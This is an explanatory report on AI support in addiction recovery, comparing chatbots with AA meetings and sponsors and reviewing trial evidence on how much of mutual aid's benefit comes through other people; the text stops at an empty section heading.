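# AI Support in Addiction Recovery When Human Relationships Are the Treatment

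## What are mutual aid, sponsorship and AI recovery support?

Mutual aid is the help that people who share a problem give one another, without pay and without professionals in charge. The best-known form in addiction is Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), a fellowship that began in 1935 when, according to its *A.A. at a Glance*, a New York stockbroker and an Ohio surgeon found that they could stay sober by helping each other. People can now get some of the same help from software. A chatbot will answer a message at three in the morning, ask about a craving and suggest a way through the next hour. Software can perhaps do a good deal for people in recovery if they mainly need advice at hand, but much less if they recover mainly through bonds with other people, such as a friend who used to drink and stopped.

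### Addiction and recovery

Substance use disorder is a pattern of alcohol or drug use that continues despite serious harm. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists eleven signs, including craving, failed attempts to cut down, neglect of work or family, and withdrawal. A person with at least two of these signs within a year meets the definition, and six or more make the disorder severe. *The Role of Mutual-Help Groups in Extending the Framework of Treatment* (Kelly and Yeterian, 2011) cites an estimate that 30 percent of Americans have an alcohol use disorder at some point in their lives. The disorder often lasts for years and takes several rounds of care, and most people who have it never go to a specialist service.

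Recovery has no single agreed definition. AA members regard alcoholism as an illness that a person can manage by not drinking but can never fully cure, so someone who has been sober for twenty years still goes to meetings as an alcoholic. Most other groups also aim for abstinence, but Moderation Management helps problem drinkers who are not dependent on alcohol to drink within limits. Researchers tend to use narrower measures, such as the share of people who stay abstinent for a year or the share of days without drinking.

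### Meetings and the Twelve Steps

An AA meeting usually lasts 60 to 90 minutes, according to the Recovery Research Institute's *Peer-Based Recovery Support*, and members run it, often in a rented room in a church or community centre. Anyone may attend an "open" meeting, while "closed" meetings are for people who want to stop drinking. Each group chooses its own format, but the outline in Alcoholics Anonymous' *What to Expect at an A.A. Meeting* is typical. A chair opens with a short statement of AA's purpose, perhaps a prayer or a moment of silence, and asks whether any newcomers would like to introduce themselves. In AA San Francisco and Marin's *Sample A.A. Meeting Format* (2026), the chair then congratulates anyone with a recent sobriety anniversary and introduces a speaker, who describes their drinking, what changed and how they live now. Other members then take turns to share, though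 nobody has to talk. Someone collects donations for the rent, and people stay on for tea or coffee. A newcomer goes home with a list of meetings and, as Alcoholics Anonymous Great Britain's *About AA Meetings* explains, the names and numbers of people to call when they feel the need to drink.

Between meetings, members work through the twelve actions in Alcoholics Anonymous' *The Twelve Steps*. In the first three, a member admits being powerless over alcohol, comes to believe that a greater power could help, and decides to rely on it. In Steps Four to Seven, the member makes a moral inventory, confesses its contents, and asks God to take the faults away. Steps Eight and Nine cover making amends to people the member has harmed, except where doing so would cause further injury. Steps Ten and Eleven turn self-examination and prayer into habits, and in Step Twelve the member carries the message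 to other alcoholics. Several steps cannot be done alone. Step Five requires confessing to "another human being," amends need the injured person, and Step Twelve needs another alcoholic. Software could easily prompt someone through a written inventory, but it could not serve as the listener in Step Five, at least for anyone who takes the text literally.

The religious language puts some people off, though AA lets each member decide what "higher power" means. In Alcoholics Anonymous Great Britain's *Membership Survey 2025* (2026), 94% said they had a higher power, but only 15% described it as religious, and 6% said it was their AA group.

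Researchers distinguish attending meetings from involvement, which means taking an active part by having a sponsor, friends to call, service duties such as making the coffee, and a "home group", the one meeting a member attends regularly and where they keep up friendships. Involvement is common among people who stay. In the United States and Canada, 89% of the members who answered AA's 2022 survey had a home group, Alcoholics Anonymous reported. When the British survey asked members what supported their recovery, 91% chose regular meetings, 86% chose working the Steps, 79% chose helping other people, and 79% chose not feeling alone. These answers are weaker evidence than they seem because they show what committed members value. More than a third of respondents had been sober for over ten years, and people who tried AA and left did not fill in the form. Alcoholics Anonymous Great Britain (2026)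 cautions that respondents were volunteers and may not reflect the whole fellowship.

### Groups without the Steps

Secular groups also offer free peer meetings, but without a higher power. SMART Recovery borrows from cognitive-behavioural therapy, counselling that works on habits of thought and action. Trained facilitators lead discussions in which participants practise techniques for coping with urges and solving problems, and SMART Recovery (2018) describes the goal as growing self-reliance. LifeRing asks for abstinence but lets members build their own plans. Its meetings often begin with members talking about their week, and members respond to one another directly, a practice many 12-step groups discourage. Women for Sobriety admits only women, and its programme consists of thirteen statements about self-worth and responsibility that members practise daily.

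None of the three uses sponsors, which matters for what software might replace. A SMART worksheet on urges can move to a phone with little loss of content, while much of what AA offers is the company of particular people. But SMART and LifeRing participants also meet weekly and get to know one another, and a person who first comes for the worksheet may keep coming because of the other participants.

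AA keeps no membership lists, so its totals are estimates based on what groups report. Its British office currently gives over two million members and more than 123,000 groups in about 180 countries. Alcoholics Anonymous' *Estimates of A.A. Groups and Members* gives 1,967,613 members and 120,455 groups at the end of 2021, with three-quarters of the members in the United States and Canada. The Recovery Research Institute credits Narcotics Anonymous (NA), the largest 12-step fellowship for drug users, with 67,000 groups in 139 countries. In NA World Services' *2025 NAWS Annual Report* (2026), NA's staff acknowledge that their count of virtual groups is well below the real number. The secular groups are far smaller. SMART Recovery UK's *Formation of SMART Recovery International marks 25th year of global operation* (2019) put SMART at over 3,000 meetings worldwide. LifeRing's *2025 Overview*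 (2026) reports 161 weekly meetings and more than 5,000 weekly participants at the end of 2025, and Women for Sobriety has roughly 300 meetings in North America. Nearly all research on mutual aid concerns the 12-step groups, so findings about "mutual aid" are mostly findings about AA.

### Sponsors, coaches and clinicians

A sponsor is a more experienced member who guides a newer one, the sponsee, without pay. In Alcoholics Anonymous' *2022 Membership Survey*, 81% of members said they had one. Newcomers find a sponsor informally, by asking someone they get on with. Alcoholics Anonymous' *Questions & Answers on Sponsorship* (2017) suggests choosing a person who has been sober for at least a year, and advises against any pairing that might turn romantic. Either side can end the arrangement, and a newcomer can choose a different sponsor.

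AA sets no timetable for sponsors, but an ordinary week based on the duties in its pamphlet might look like this. On Tuesday the sponsor goes to a meeting with the sponsee and introduces them to two people. On Thursday evening the sponsee phones after a row at home, wanting a drink, and the sponsor talks about a similar night of their own. At the weekend they spend an hour on one of the Steps. In between, they text, and the sponsor suggests trying a different meeting and perhaps invites the sponsee along to visit someone who has just asked AA for help. A sponsor is also supposed to say "I don't know" when a problem is outside their experience, and to point the sponsee to a doctor or counsellor when one would help more.

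Two features of sponsorship matter for any attempt to automate it. First, sponsors are supposed to become less central over time. AA tells newcomers to rely on the programme, and to call another member or go to a meeting when their sponsor doesn't pick up the phone. It calls sponsorship a "bridge" to other alcoholics. Second, sponsorship can help the sponsor too. AA's founding story begins with Bill W., a few months sober and badly tempted to drink, looking for another alcoholic to talk to for the sake of his own sobriety. Researchers call the benefit people get from helping others with the same problem the helper effect. A sponsee who turns to a chatbot may get decent advice, but no other recovering person gets the chance to benefit from giving it.

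Peer recovery coaches have also been through addiction, but they support patients as trained and often paid workers in a clinic, hospital or community service. A coach has a caseload, working hours and a supervisor. The coach may help someone find housing, keep appointments or apply for a job, which AA as an organisation declines to do. Coaches may also recommend any route to recovery, while a sponsor teaches the Twelve Steps. Coaching often ends when the service discharges the patient, but sponsorship can last for decades.

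Twelve-step facilitation is professional counselling that aims to get a patient to join a 12-step group and take part in it. The counsellor does not run AA meetings. Kelly and Yeterian describe the work as explaining what to expect, clearing up myths, putting the patient in touch with a current member, and then discussing how the meetings went and what got in the way of attending. Twelve-step facilitation is useful to researchers because they can randomly assign patients to a counsellor who encourages them to join AA, while they can hardly assign people to a voluntary, anonymous fellowship itself.

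### Five kinds of digital tool

Writers on "digital recovery support" often group together tools that have little in common. In an online meeting, people use software to talk to each other. AA groups meet by video and telephone, and LifeRing also holds meetings in typed chat. About three-quarters of the members in AA's 2022 survey had attended a virtual meeting, although 79% preferred to meet in person. A tracking app counts sober days, logs cravings or sends reminders, without any conversation.

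A rule-based chatbot follows scripted dialogue paths. If the user taps "I have a craving", the program returns a breathing exercise that somebody wrote in advance and a clinician may have checked. Its developers know everything it might tell a user, but it often fails when a user types something they did not foresee. A language-model chatbot composes each reply with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can respond in detail to a user's account of an argument at home and, if its developers have built in a memory, refer to it the next week. It can also give bad advice that no one has reviewed.

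An AI companion is a chatbot that people use, or a company sells, for friendship, romance or emotional support. The term describes a use more than a technology, so someone who talks to a general-purpose assistant about loneliness every night is using it as a companion, even if it wasn't designed for that. Chatbots have no experience of addiction, so any account one gives of its own recovery is fictional.

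### Mediators and mechanisms

To judge which of these tools could do a helper's work, researchers need to know what the helper contributes. They usually look for a mediator, a measured change that statistically accounts for part of the link between a treatment and its outcome. For example, researchers might randomly assign 200 people with alcohol problems so that 100 get a personal introduction to a mutual aid group and 100 get a leaflet. After six months they ask everyone whether they have made a sober friend, and after a year they count who is abstinent.

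| | Abstinent, with a sober friend | Abstinent, without one | Abstinent in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 36 of 60 (60%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 50 of 100 |
| Leaflet | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 30 of 100 |

The introduction raises abstinence by 20 percentage points. It also raises the share of people with a sober friend from 20% to 60%, and within each row, people with such a friend have a 25-point higher rate of abstinence. Multiplying the 40-point increase in friendship by this 25-point difference gives the indirect effect, the part of the benefit that runs through friendship (0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10 points). The other 10 points are the direct effect, the gap between the two rows when we compare only people who have a sober friend, or only people who don't. Friendship therefore mediates half of the benefit.

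These results do not prove that friendship produced those 10 points. A mediator is evidence of a mechanism, the process that produces the outcome, but not proof of one. Participants were randomly assigned to receive an introduction, but not to make friends. People who were more motivated to stop drinking may have been better at both making sober friends and staying sober. Some may have stopped first and found sober friends afterwards, as their drinking companions drifted away. Friendship may also reflect something unmeasured, such as the number of meetings a person attended. Measuring friendship well before abstinence helps establish which came first. A further experiment that deliberately changed friendship would test more directly whether it is the mechanism.

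Studies of AA have examined several possible mediators of its effects. One is change in a person's social network, meaning the people who matter to them. Researchers classify these people as "pro-abstinence" if they support not drinking and "pro-drinking" if they encourage it. Another is abstinence self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can avoid drinking or drug use in a given situation. Software might well build that confidence, but it cannot join someone's network as a sober friend in the sense these studies measure.

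### Substitute, supplement or bridge

A chatbot can be a substitute for human support, a supplement to it, or a bridge to it. For the sponsee who wants a drink on Thursday night, the chatbot is a substitute if they talk to it and have no sponsor, or no longer call the one they have. It is a supplement if they talk to it at midnight and to their sponsor the next morning. It is a bridge if it finds them a meeting for Friday and helps them get there. One product can play all three roles, sometimes for the same user in the same month, and a supplement can become a substitute without anyone intending it. Researchers use the word "displacement" for a drop in human contact caused by a technology. Low contact among heavy users does not by itself show displacement, because lonely people may turn to chatbots more.

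These roles call for different experiments, and evidence about one can easily be mistaken for evidence about another. Comparing AI with no help, for instance by offering an app to half of a waiting list, shows whether the tool helps people who would otherwise have nothing. This matters because many people with a disorder never reach a service, but it does not show that the app could replace a sponsor. Testing that requires comparing AI with human help, and the result depends heavily on which human help researchers choose. A stranger's single text message is much easier to match than the support of someone who has answered the phone for two years. Comparing human help plus AI with human help alone tests the tool as a supplement. Researchers who do this also need to record how often people see and call one another, or they may report a small gain in abstinence and miss that participants have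 stopped phoning their sponsors. A bridge can be tested with any of these comparisons, but the outcomes to count are how many people got to a meeting and how many were still going months later.

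## How much of the benefit of mutual aid comes through other people?

Before researchers could work out how much of mutual aid's benefit comes through other people, they had to show that there was a benefit, and this took a long time. Keith Humphreys, a psychologist who studies AA, explained why in Washington Monthly. Problem drinkers who attend AA do much better than those who don't, but they may have differed from the start, for example by being keener to change or in better mental health. Random assignment would remove this selection bias, so the main trials have randomly assigned patients to 12-step facilitation, as a stand-in for AA itself, or to another kind of counselling.

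### Does AA reduce drinking?

In 2020 Kelly, Humphreys and Ferri pooled this research in a Cochrane systematic review, *Alcoholics Anonymous and other 12-step programs for alcohol use disorder*. The review covered 27 studies with 10,565 participants. In most of them the comparison group got another established treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) or motivational enhancement therapy, a short course of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The results therefore mostly show how facilitation compares with good professional care. The gap between facilitation and no help could be larger.

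The clearest result was for continuous abstinence, or not drinking at all over the period. Patients whose counsellors followed a written facilitation manual were more likely to achieve it at 12 months (risk ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.42). In groups of equal size, about 121 patients stayed abstinent after facilitation for every 100 after the other treatments. An advantage at the lower end of the interval would be trivial, but the effect was much the same at 24 and 36 months, and the reviewers rated the 12-month evidence as high-certainty.

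Other outcomes hardly differed in the first year. Facilitation patients had about 3 percentage points more abstinent days at 12 months, with an interval from 4 points fewer to 10 points more. They drank about as much on drinking days as other patients and had about as many problems from drinking. The gap in abstinent days was wider at 24 months, about 13 points, but that figure comes from two studies with 302 people. This pattern would be expected from a programme like AA, which urges members to stop completely and has little to offer people who only want to drink less.

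Richard Saitz's *Are Alcoholics Anonymous and Other 12-step Programs Effective for Alcohol Use Disorder?* argued that the review proved less than it seemed to. By his count, the main findings came from just over 3,000 of the review's 10,000 participants. The 12-month abstinence result pooled only two trials, one with 1,726 patients and one with 210. Across the two, 42% of patients were abstinent with the AA-oriented treatment and 35% with the comparison treatments, or about one more abstinent patient for every 14 treated. His more important objection was that the trials tested professional counselling that supported AA attendance, or intensive referral to AA, not AA itself. He accepted that AA may help some people. *Let's not turn back the clock* (2021), a critique in the journal *Alcohol and Alcoholism*, raised some doubts about the trials' internal validity and more serious ones about whether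 their findings apply to ordinary treatment services.

Project MATCH, the larger of the two trials, ran at nine sites in the United States. It gave patients 12 sessions of facilitation, 12 of CBT or four of motivational enhancement therapy over 12 weeks. Among outpatients, according to Kelly and Yeterian, 24% of the facilitation group stayed abstinent for the whole year after treatment, against 15% and 14% in the other two groups. Three years on, 36% of the facilitation group reported abstinence, against 24% after CBT and 27% after motivational therapy. The counselling lasted only three months, so something else probably sustained the difference. AA is the obvious candidate because the facilitation counsellors had urged patients to attend.

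Researchers have tested that explanation by asking whether facilitation works by raising AA attendance. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that it largely does, through AA participation that continues after the counselling ends. In *Estimating the efficacy of Alcoholics Anonymous without self-selection bias* (2014), Humphreys, Janet Blodgett and Todd Wagner estimated the effect of attendance itself. The Incidental Economist's *Alcoholics Anonymous and the Challenge of Evidence-Based Medicine* explains the idea with a hypothetical trial in which half the patients would go to AA whichever group they were assigned to, and a quarter would never go. Random assignment then changes attendance only for the remaining quarter. If the facilitation group as a whole does 5 points better, and facilitation helps only by getting people to AA, the whole difference must come from that quarter, so the benefit of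 AA for them is 5 ÷ 0.25, or 20 points.

Humphreys and his co-authors applied this method to data from five randomised trials. In a pooled sample of 1,582 people, the extra attendance that came from random assignment led to more abstinent days at both 3 and 15 months. It made no difference in a separate group of 774 patients, many of whom were already going to AA often. The result answers part of Saitz's objection, since it concerns meetings and is free of selection bias. But the calculation assumes, as in the made-up trial, that facilitation does nothing except get people to AA. A counsellor who spends 12 hours discussing alcohol with a patient may well help in other ways. This is less worrying because the comparison groups also had counselling, though of a different kind.

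Richard Longabaugh and colleagues followed 806 Project MATCH outpatients for three years in *Network support for drinking, Alcoholics Anonymous and long-term matching effects* (1998). Patients whose friends and family supported their drinking did better with facilitation than with motivational therapy. These patients were also more likely to get involved in AA if they had been in the facilitation group, and this involvement accounted for part of their better results. AA seems to have been most useful to people who had few sober people around them.

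### Dividing up the benefit

*Determining the relative importance of the mechanisms of behavior change within Alcoholics Anonymous* (Kelly, Hoeppner and colleagues, 2012) is the most detailed attempt to divide AA's benefit into parts. It used data on all 1,726 Project MATCH patients, 952 of whom joined as outpatients and 774 after more intensive treatment.

The researchers counted how many AA meetings each patient attended during the three months of treatment. At nine months they measured six possible mediators. Two covered the pro-abstinence and pro-drinking members of the patient's social network. Two covered the patient's confidence in staying abstinent, one in social situations and the other at times of low mood or anger. The last two were depression and spiritual or religious practice. They measured drinking at 15 months. This order makes it harder to argue that people stopped drinking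 first and acquired sober friends afterwards, but it cannot rule that out, because someone may already have stopped by month nine.

Kelly and his co-authors then tested all six mediators together. Earlier studies had tested them one at a time, which counts the same benefit twice when mediators overlap. For example, a patient with three new sober friends will often feel more confident too, and an analysis of confidence alone would attribute some of the friends' effect to confidence. The table shows the result for outpatients, measured by the percentage of days abstinent.

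| | Share of the explained part | Share of AA's whole association with days abstinent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the social network | 64% (33% + 31%) | about 27% |
| Self-efficacy in social situations | about 27% | about 12% |
| The other three mediators | about 9% | about 4% |
| All six mediators | 100% | 43% |
| Unexplained | | 57% |

The figure in the first row is 0.43 × 0.64, or a little over 27%. So network changes make up most of what the mediators explain, but only about a quarter of AA's total benefit. Summaries that attribute "most" of the benefit to social change have usually quoted the share of what the mediators explain, not the share of the total. The mediators explained more in other parts of the analysis, up to 67%. Among the aftercare patients, who had more severe problems, spirituality and lower depression also played a part.

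The table breaks down an association, which may partly reflect selection bias. Project MATCH randomly assigned patients to counselling, but patients chose how many meetings to attend.

### Is self-efficacy social?

If self-efficacy in social situations counts as a benefit from other people, the human share in the table rises from 27% to about 39%. However, the measure covers only how confident someone is that they could stay sober in a social setting, such as a wedding or a friend's birthday, and doesn't record where that confidence came from.

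The psychologist Albert Bandura developed the concept of self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do something. He thought people gain it in four ways: they succeed at the thing themselves, they watch someone similar succeed, other people encourage them, or they notice that they feel calm where they used to feel anxious. Software could help with most of these. A chatbot can rehearse with a user how to turn down a drink, remind them that they managed it last month, and talk them through their nerves beforehand. It is less able to provide the example of someone similar succeeding, because it has never had to resist a drink itself, as several people at an AA meeting will have.

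The mediation data cannot separate these routes, because a patient who became confident by practising refusals with a therapist gets the same score as one who became confident by watching a sponsor at a party. Software may therefore be able to supply some of the extra 12 points, but Project MATCH does not show how many.

### What could the other 57% be?

The unexplained part is larger than any of the explained ones, and several different things could be in it.

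Some of the benefit may come from help that Kelly and his co-authors did not measure. *Changing network support for drinking*, a research commentary on UNIAD, a Brazilian site about alcohol and drugs, lists other ways in which mutual aid might work. They include seeing sober role models, helping others, enjoying activities without alcohol, keeping a regular check on oneself, and being able to get help at any hour. A phone can provide daily checks and round-the-clock help, but a sober role model has to be someone who has lived that life. The next section covers research on sponsorship and helping others.

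Measurement error probably also lowers estimates of how much of the benefit comes through other people, because a questionnaire about a patient's friends captures only roughly how much those friends matter. For example, if a quarter of the variation in network scores were random noise, the estimated contribution of networks would be about a quarter too low, and a measured 27% would mean a true figure closer to 36%.

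Part of the 57% could also reflect selection bias rather than a benefit of AA. People who are determined to stop drinking may go to more meetings and also drink less for reasons unrelated to the meetings. Their determination could inflate the network share too, since they may be better at dropping their drinking friends. Measurement error and selection therefore push the estimate in opposite directions, so the true contribution of other people could be higher or lower than 27%.

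Later work has not produced a firmer number. The Gambling Clinic's *Identifying Mechanisms of Change in Alcoholics Anonymous*, a research brief from a university group in Tennessee, draws on 18 mediation studies. Single measures of the social network accounted for 16% to 23% of AA's effect on drinking, and the combined figure was 50% in one study. Self-efficacy accounted for 17% to 43%. These figures can't meaningfully be added together because the studies used different patients and mediators, but they suggest that self-efficacy is a serious competing explanation to the network.

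### AA's own explanation

AA explains its results differently. The last of the Twelve Steps describes a "spiritual awakening" as the result of working the others, and on that view sober friends are helpful but secondary. The evidence suggests a smaller role for spirituality. According to a brief from The Gambling Clinic, it accounts for 11% to 22% of AA's effect, and it still explains some of the effect after researchers account for social networks and self-efficacy. But the brief also suggests that spirituality and community may be so closely linked in AA that they are a single ingredient. Someone who prays with a home group, confesses to a sponsor and makes amends to a brother is doing something both spiritual and social. A minority of British members even name their AA group as their higher power. If the two are one ingredient, some of the benefit that researchers have attributed to spirituality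 comes through other people.

*A comparison of recovery benefits associated with participation in SMART Recovery* (Kelly, Boorman and O'Connor, 2026) followed 361 people who were starting a new attempt at recovery. Over six months, the share of days on which SMART members drank fell from 45% to 23%, while the share for AA members fell from 39% to 29%. SMART members attended fewer meetings, and their programme has no sponsors or higher power. However, people chose their own group, and SMART members started with less severe problems and higher incomes: 72% had an income of at least $50,000, against 26% in AA. People who joined neither group also improved, from 54% of days to 33%, so much of the change in every group may have come from the fact that the study recruited people as they were deciding to stop. The study suggests that many people can recover without a spiritual programme, but it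 offers little evidence about recovery without other people, since SMART members still met in person or on calls.

### Do changes in friends come first?

For social networks to be part of how AA works, AA has to change them and the change has to affect drinking. Recent studies support one of these steps better than the other.

Levitt, Rahman and colleagues, in *Changes in alcohol‐related social network composition* (2026), studied adults in Boston and in Hamilton, Ontario, who had begun a serious attempt to recover. They picked out 71 people who had raised their AA attendance by at least one meeting a week over six weeks, and matched each with someone of similar background and drinking history who had not. Each participant described up to 20 people in their network and how much those people drank. After six weeks the AA group drank on 6% of days and the matched group on 31%. People in the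 AA group's networks also drank less often and less severely, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the gap in drinking days.

The gap in drinking is very large, perhaps too large to credit to six weeks of meetings. People matched on age, sex and past drinking can still differ in how much they want to stop. The researchers also interviewed people only twice, so they measured the friends and the drinking at the same moment. Someone who quit drinking in week one may well have stopped seeing their drinking companions by week six. The same team tested impulsivity in a near-identical comparison from the same group of participants (Levitt, Belisario and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Impulsivity as a Mechanism of Behaviour Change for 12-step Engagement*). People who went to more meetings became less impulsive in some respects, but this did not explain their drinking. That makes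 the network result a little more persuasive, because it shows that not everything that improves during early recovery turns up as a mediator.

An earlier study with better-timed measurements found no sign that meetings help by changing people's friends. Kelly, Stout and colleagues (2014), in *Young Adults, Social Networks, and Addiction Recovery*, followed 302 people aged 18 to 24 after residential treatment, measuring 12-step attendance at three months, friendships at six months and substance use at twelve. Over the year, the average number of close friends who regularly used alcohol or drugs fell from 2.6 to 1.1, and the number who abstained or rarely used rose from 1.3 to 2.1. Friends of both kinds strongly predicted later use, and people who went to more meetings had more abstinent days. But going to more meetings did not reliably predict a change in friends. These young people seem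 to have found safer friends and benefited from meetings separately.

Kelly and his co-authors suspect that age is the reason. Only about 13% or 14% of AA and NA members were under 30, so a 20-year-old may get good advice at a meeting but not make friends there. The study may also have missed some new relationships, because it asked for up to five of a person's closest friends, and a participant could easily have left out a sponsor they phoned every night. Either way, these young people benefited from 12-step groups in ways that did not depend on replacing their friends. Kelly's team suggests that they gained motivation, confidence and coping skills.

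Much of the evidence on how AA works comes from a small group of researchers who use similar measures, so agreement between their studies is weaker support than the same agreement between independent researchers would be. John Kelly, for example, is an author of the Cochrane review, the 2012 analysis, the young-adult study and both of Levitt's papers. This doesn't count against any one of these studies, and his own group published the negative result.

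In *From alcohol and other drug treatment mediator to mechanism to implementation*, Maisto, Moskal and colleagues (2024) used 11 earlier reviews to identify the best-supported mediators of alcohol and drug treatment, which were self-efficacy, social support and craving. They then assessed 48 individual studies of these mediators against a checklist by the psychologists Alan Kazdin and Matthew Nock for deciding whether a mediator is a mechanism. They looked at whether the link between mediator and outcome was strong, specific to that mediator and consistent across studies, and whether more change in the mediator went with more change in the outcome. They also considered whether the mediator changed first, whether experiments that altered it altered the outcome, and whether the explanation was plausible. They concluded that all three are probably mechanisms and that clinicians should start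 using them. The review covers professional treatment, so it bears on AA only indirectly. Two of the three mechanisms, self-efficacy and craving, are states of the individual that a well-made program might influence.

The item on experiments is the hardest to satisfy. A matched comparison like Levitt's can show that AA, friends and sobriety are correlated. A mediation analysis inside a randomised trial gives stronger evidence, but its last link, from friendships to drinking, is still a correlation. *Examining the role of reinforcing activities and time horizon in recovery*, a commentary on recovery research, recommends randomly assigning people to a treatment meant to change the suspected mechanism, and cites 12-step facilitation as proof that such a trial can work. This design comes closest to isolating the effect of friendship, though it doesn't do so perfectly because the therapist does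 other things too.

### Trials that set out to change the network

Mark Litt and colleagues at the University of Connecticut have run two such trials. In the first, published in 2009 and described in UNIAD's commentary, they recruited 210 people with drinking problems through advertisements and offered each 12 weekly one-hour sessions. One group had Network Support, which uses AA mainly as a place to meet people who don't drink. Therapists played down the Twelve Steps and encouraged patients to avoid friends who drank, make sober ones and find things to do that didn't involve alcohol. A second group had the same treatment plus a prize draw, which patients could enter by proving they had done a task such as having coffee with a non-drinking friend. The third had case management, in which a therapist identified practical obstacles to abstinence and referred patients to services.

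Towards the end of two years of follow-up, Network Support patients avoided drinking on about 80% of days, compared with just over 60% in the other two groups. About 40% had been completely abstinent, compared with fewer than 30%. They had gained more non-drinking friends, attended AA more and become more confident, and these changes accounted for part of their advantage. They had mostly kept their drinking friends too. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, Network Support did not reduce social support for drinking any more than case management did. This is the same trial of 210 people that Cochrane pooled with Project MATCH, so it can't independently confirm the review's main result.

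The prize draw made things worse. Patients who were offered prizes did well while the prizes lasted but then slipped back, and their networks ended up no more supportive of abstinence than those of patients whose therapists had never mentioned friends. UNIAD's commentary suggests that the prizes distracted patients from the rewards of company itself, such as praise from people who know how hard abstinence is, and that patients came to rely on the prizes and never built up confidence. Both explanations are guesses made after the results were known, but they may be relevant to designers of recovery apps that give points or badges for attending meetings.

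For the second trial, in 2016, Litt's team chose a tougher comparison. Recovery Research Institute's *Network Support* reports that the team assigned 96 people to Network Support, now with training in social skills, and 97 to CBT. Both groups attended about seven of the 12 sessions. Over two years, the share of days abstinent rose from around 20% to about 70% with Network Support and 65% with CBT. Network Support patients also had fewer problems from drinking, but heavy drinking days and overall rates of complete abstinence were similar. Again, sober friends, AA attendance and self-efficacy explained part of the difference.

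The British trial was much larger and found no advantage for network-based treatment. *Effectiveness of treatment for alcohol problems* (UKATT Research Team, 2005) reported on 742 clients at seven sites around Birmingham, Cardiff and Leeds. They were randomly assigned to eight sessions of social behaviour and network therapy, which helps people build a network that supports change, or three sessions of motivational enhancement therapy. Both groups cut their drinking by almost half. The trial was large enough to detect a small difference between them, but the only significant one, in physical health at three months, was probably due to chance.

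| Trial | Network treatment compared with | Days abstinent: network treatment | Days abstinent: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litt and colleagues, first trial (210 people) | Case management, or the same treatment with prizes | about 80% | just over 60% |
| Litt and colleagues, second trial (193 people) | CBT | about 70% | about 65% |
| UK Alcohol Treatment Trial (742 people) | Motivational enhancement therapy | 46.6% | 45.4% |

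Part of the explanation is the choice of comparison treatment. The advantage shrinks from about 20 points to 5 as the rival treatment gets stronger, and it disappears against motivational therapy, which researchers chose for the British trial because it already had a good record. The therapists also used networks differently. Those in the British trial worked with the family and friends clients already had, and brought them into sessions if possible, while Litt's sent patients out to meet new people who didn't drink. UNIAD's commentary regards this as the most basic difference between the trials, because a husband or workmate has a history with the client and may drink too. Both therapists and clients in the British trial named the involvement of such people as the least useful part of a session more often than any other part, though even more of them named it among the most useful.

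The second American trial suggests that what helps is new sober company, whether from AA or elsewhere. About half of the Network Support patients never went to an AA meeting in 27 months, despite being encouraged to. Patients who found abstinent friends elsewhere, such as through a hobby or a class, benefited as much from them as patients who found them in AA. But the CBT group came within 5 points of the Network Support group without any therapist working on their friendships. CBT consists largely of recognising risky situations and practising ways to cope with them, which is the kind of content that software can most easily deliver. Its patients still had a human therapist, and about 40% of them chose to go to AA, so the 5-point gap probably understates what other people contributed in both groups.

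## What does a sponsor contribute, and does helping others help the helper?

Studies of social networks count a member's sober friends but rarely examine what each one does. Sponsors are easier to study separately, because members know whether they have one. Selection is again a problem, because newcomers find their own sponsors rather than being assigned one at random. Among the 18- to 24-year-olds whom Kelly's team followed after residential treatment, 208 had a sponsor at some point and 92 never did. The sponsored group entered the study with more serious problems and more motivation to abstain, according to Recovery Research Institute's *Benefits of the "Therapeutic" Alliance Between Sponsor & Sponsee in 12-step Groups*. A simple comparison of the two groups could therefore make sponsorship look either more or less helpful than it is.

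### Having a sponsor

Tonigan and Rice (2010), in *Is it beneficial to have an alcoholics anonymous sponsor?*, tried to separate the effect of having a sponsor from that of everything else in AA. They recruited 253 people from AA and outpatient clinics, excluding those with long histories of either, and got complete data from 182. Having a sponsor predicted abstinence from alcohol, marijuana and cocaine early in a person's time in AA, even after controlling for motivation, treatment and other AA activities, but it did not later on. The results cover 12 months, so "early" probably means the first few months.

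The fading effect fits AA's view that a sponsor should become less central over time. The effect may also have faded because members who did badly without a sponsor had already left. Other work suggests that many people can eventually manage with less sponsorship. Chestnut Health Systems' *Science of Sponsorship Update*, a research summary, cites a seven-year study in which half of the people who reduced contact with their sponsor stayed completely abstinent.

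A trial with stimulant users came closer to an experiment. In *Predictors and outcomes of twelve-step sponsorship of stimulant users*, Wendt, Hallgren and colleagues (2017) analysed data on 471 patients at ten American treatment programmes, most of them dependent on cocaine. Researchers randomly assigned about half to STAGE-12, a form of 12-step facilitation that replaced eight sessions of usual treatment. One session was entirely about sponsorship, and counsellors put patients in touch with current 12-step members. Patients assigned to STAGE-12 had twice the odds of having a sponsor at the end of treatment, and the difference was still there a month later.

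Patients who had a sponsor when treatment ended also did better a month later, whichever treatment they had received. The Recovery Research Institute's *Mounting Evidence of the Benefits of 12-step Sponsors* reports that they were about 50% more likely to be off stimulants and 33% more likely to have no illicit drug use or drug problems. The difference for alcohol was too small to be reliable.

The trial randomised encouragement to find a sponsor, not sponsorship itself, and the researchers did not test whether sponsors explained the programme's results. Patients' initial readiness for 12-step groups and their belief that addiction is a disease did not predict who would end up with a sponsor, which counts against the idea that only patients already committed to the 12-step approach get one. But patients who went to more meetings and read more 12-step literature during treatment were more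 likely to have a sponsor, so general effort could still explain both the sponsorship and the abstinence.

The quality of the relationship seems to matter too. Kelly, Greene and Bergman (2016) adapted a ten-item questionnaire from one that measures the bond between therapist and patient, and gave it to 153 of the young adults with sponsors. Respondents rated statements such as "I believe my sponsor likes me." Those with a stronger bond attended and took part in 12-step groups more and had more abstinent days, even after the researchers controlled for motivation and contact with the sponsor outside meetings.

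The researchers also checked whether the stronger bond or the abstinence came first. A stronger bond at one interview predicted more abstinence at the next, with a correlation of about 0.2, while abstinence did not predict a stronger bond later. That correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in abstinence, and these figures were not adjusted for motivation. The effect may therefore be small, but its timing is what we would expect if a good relationship helps people stay sober.

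### The missing link to sober friends

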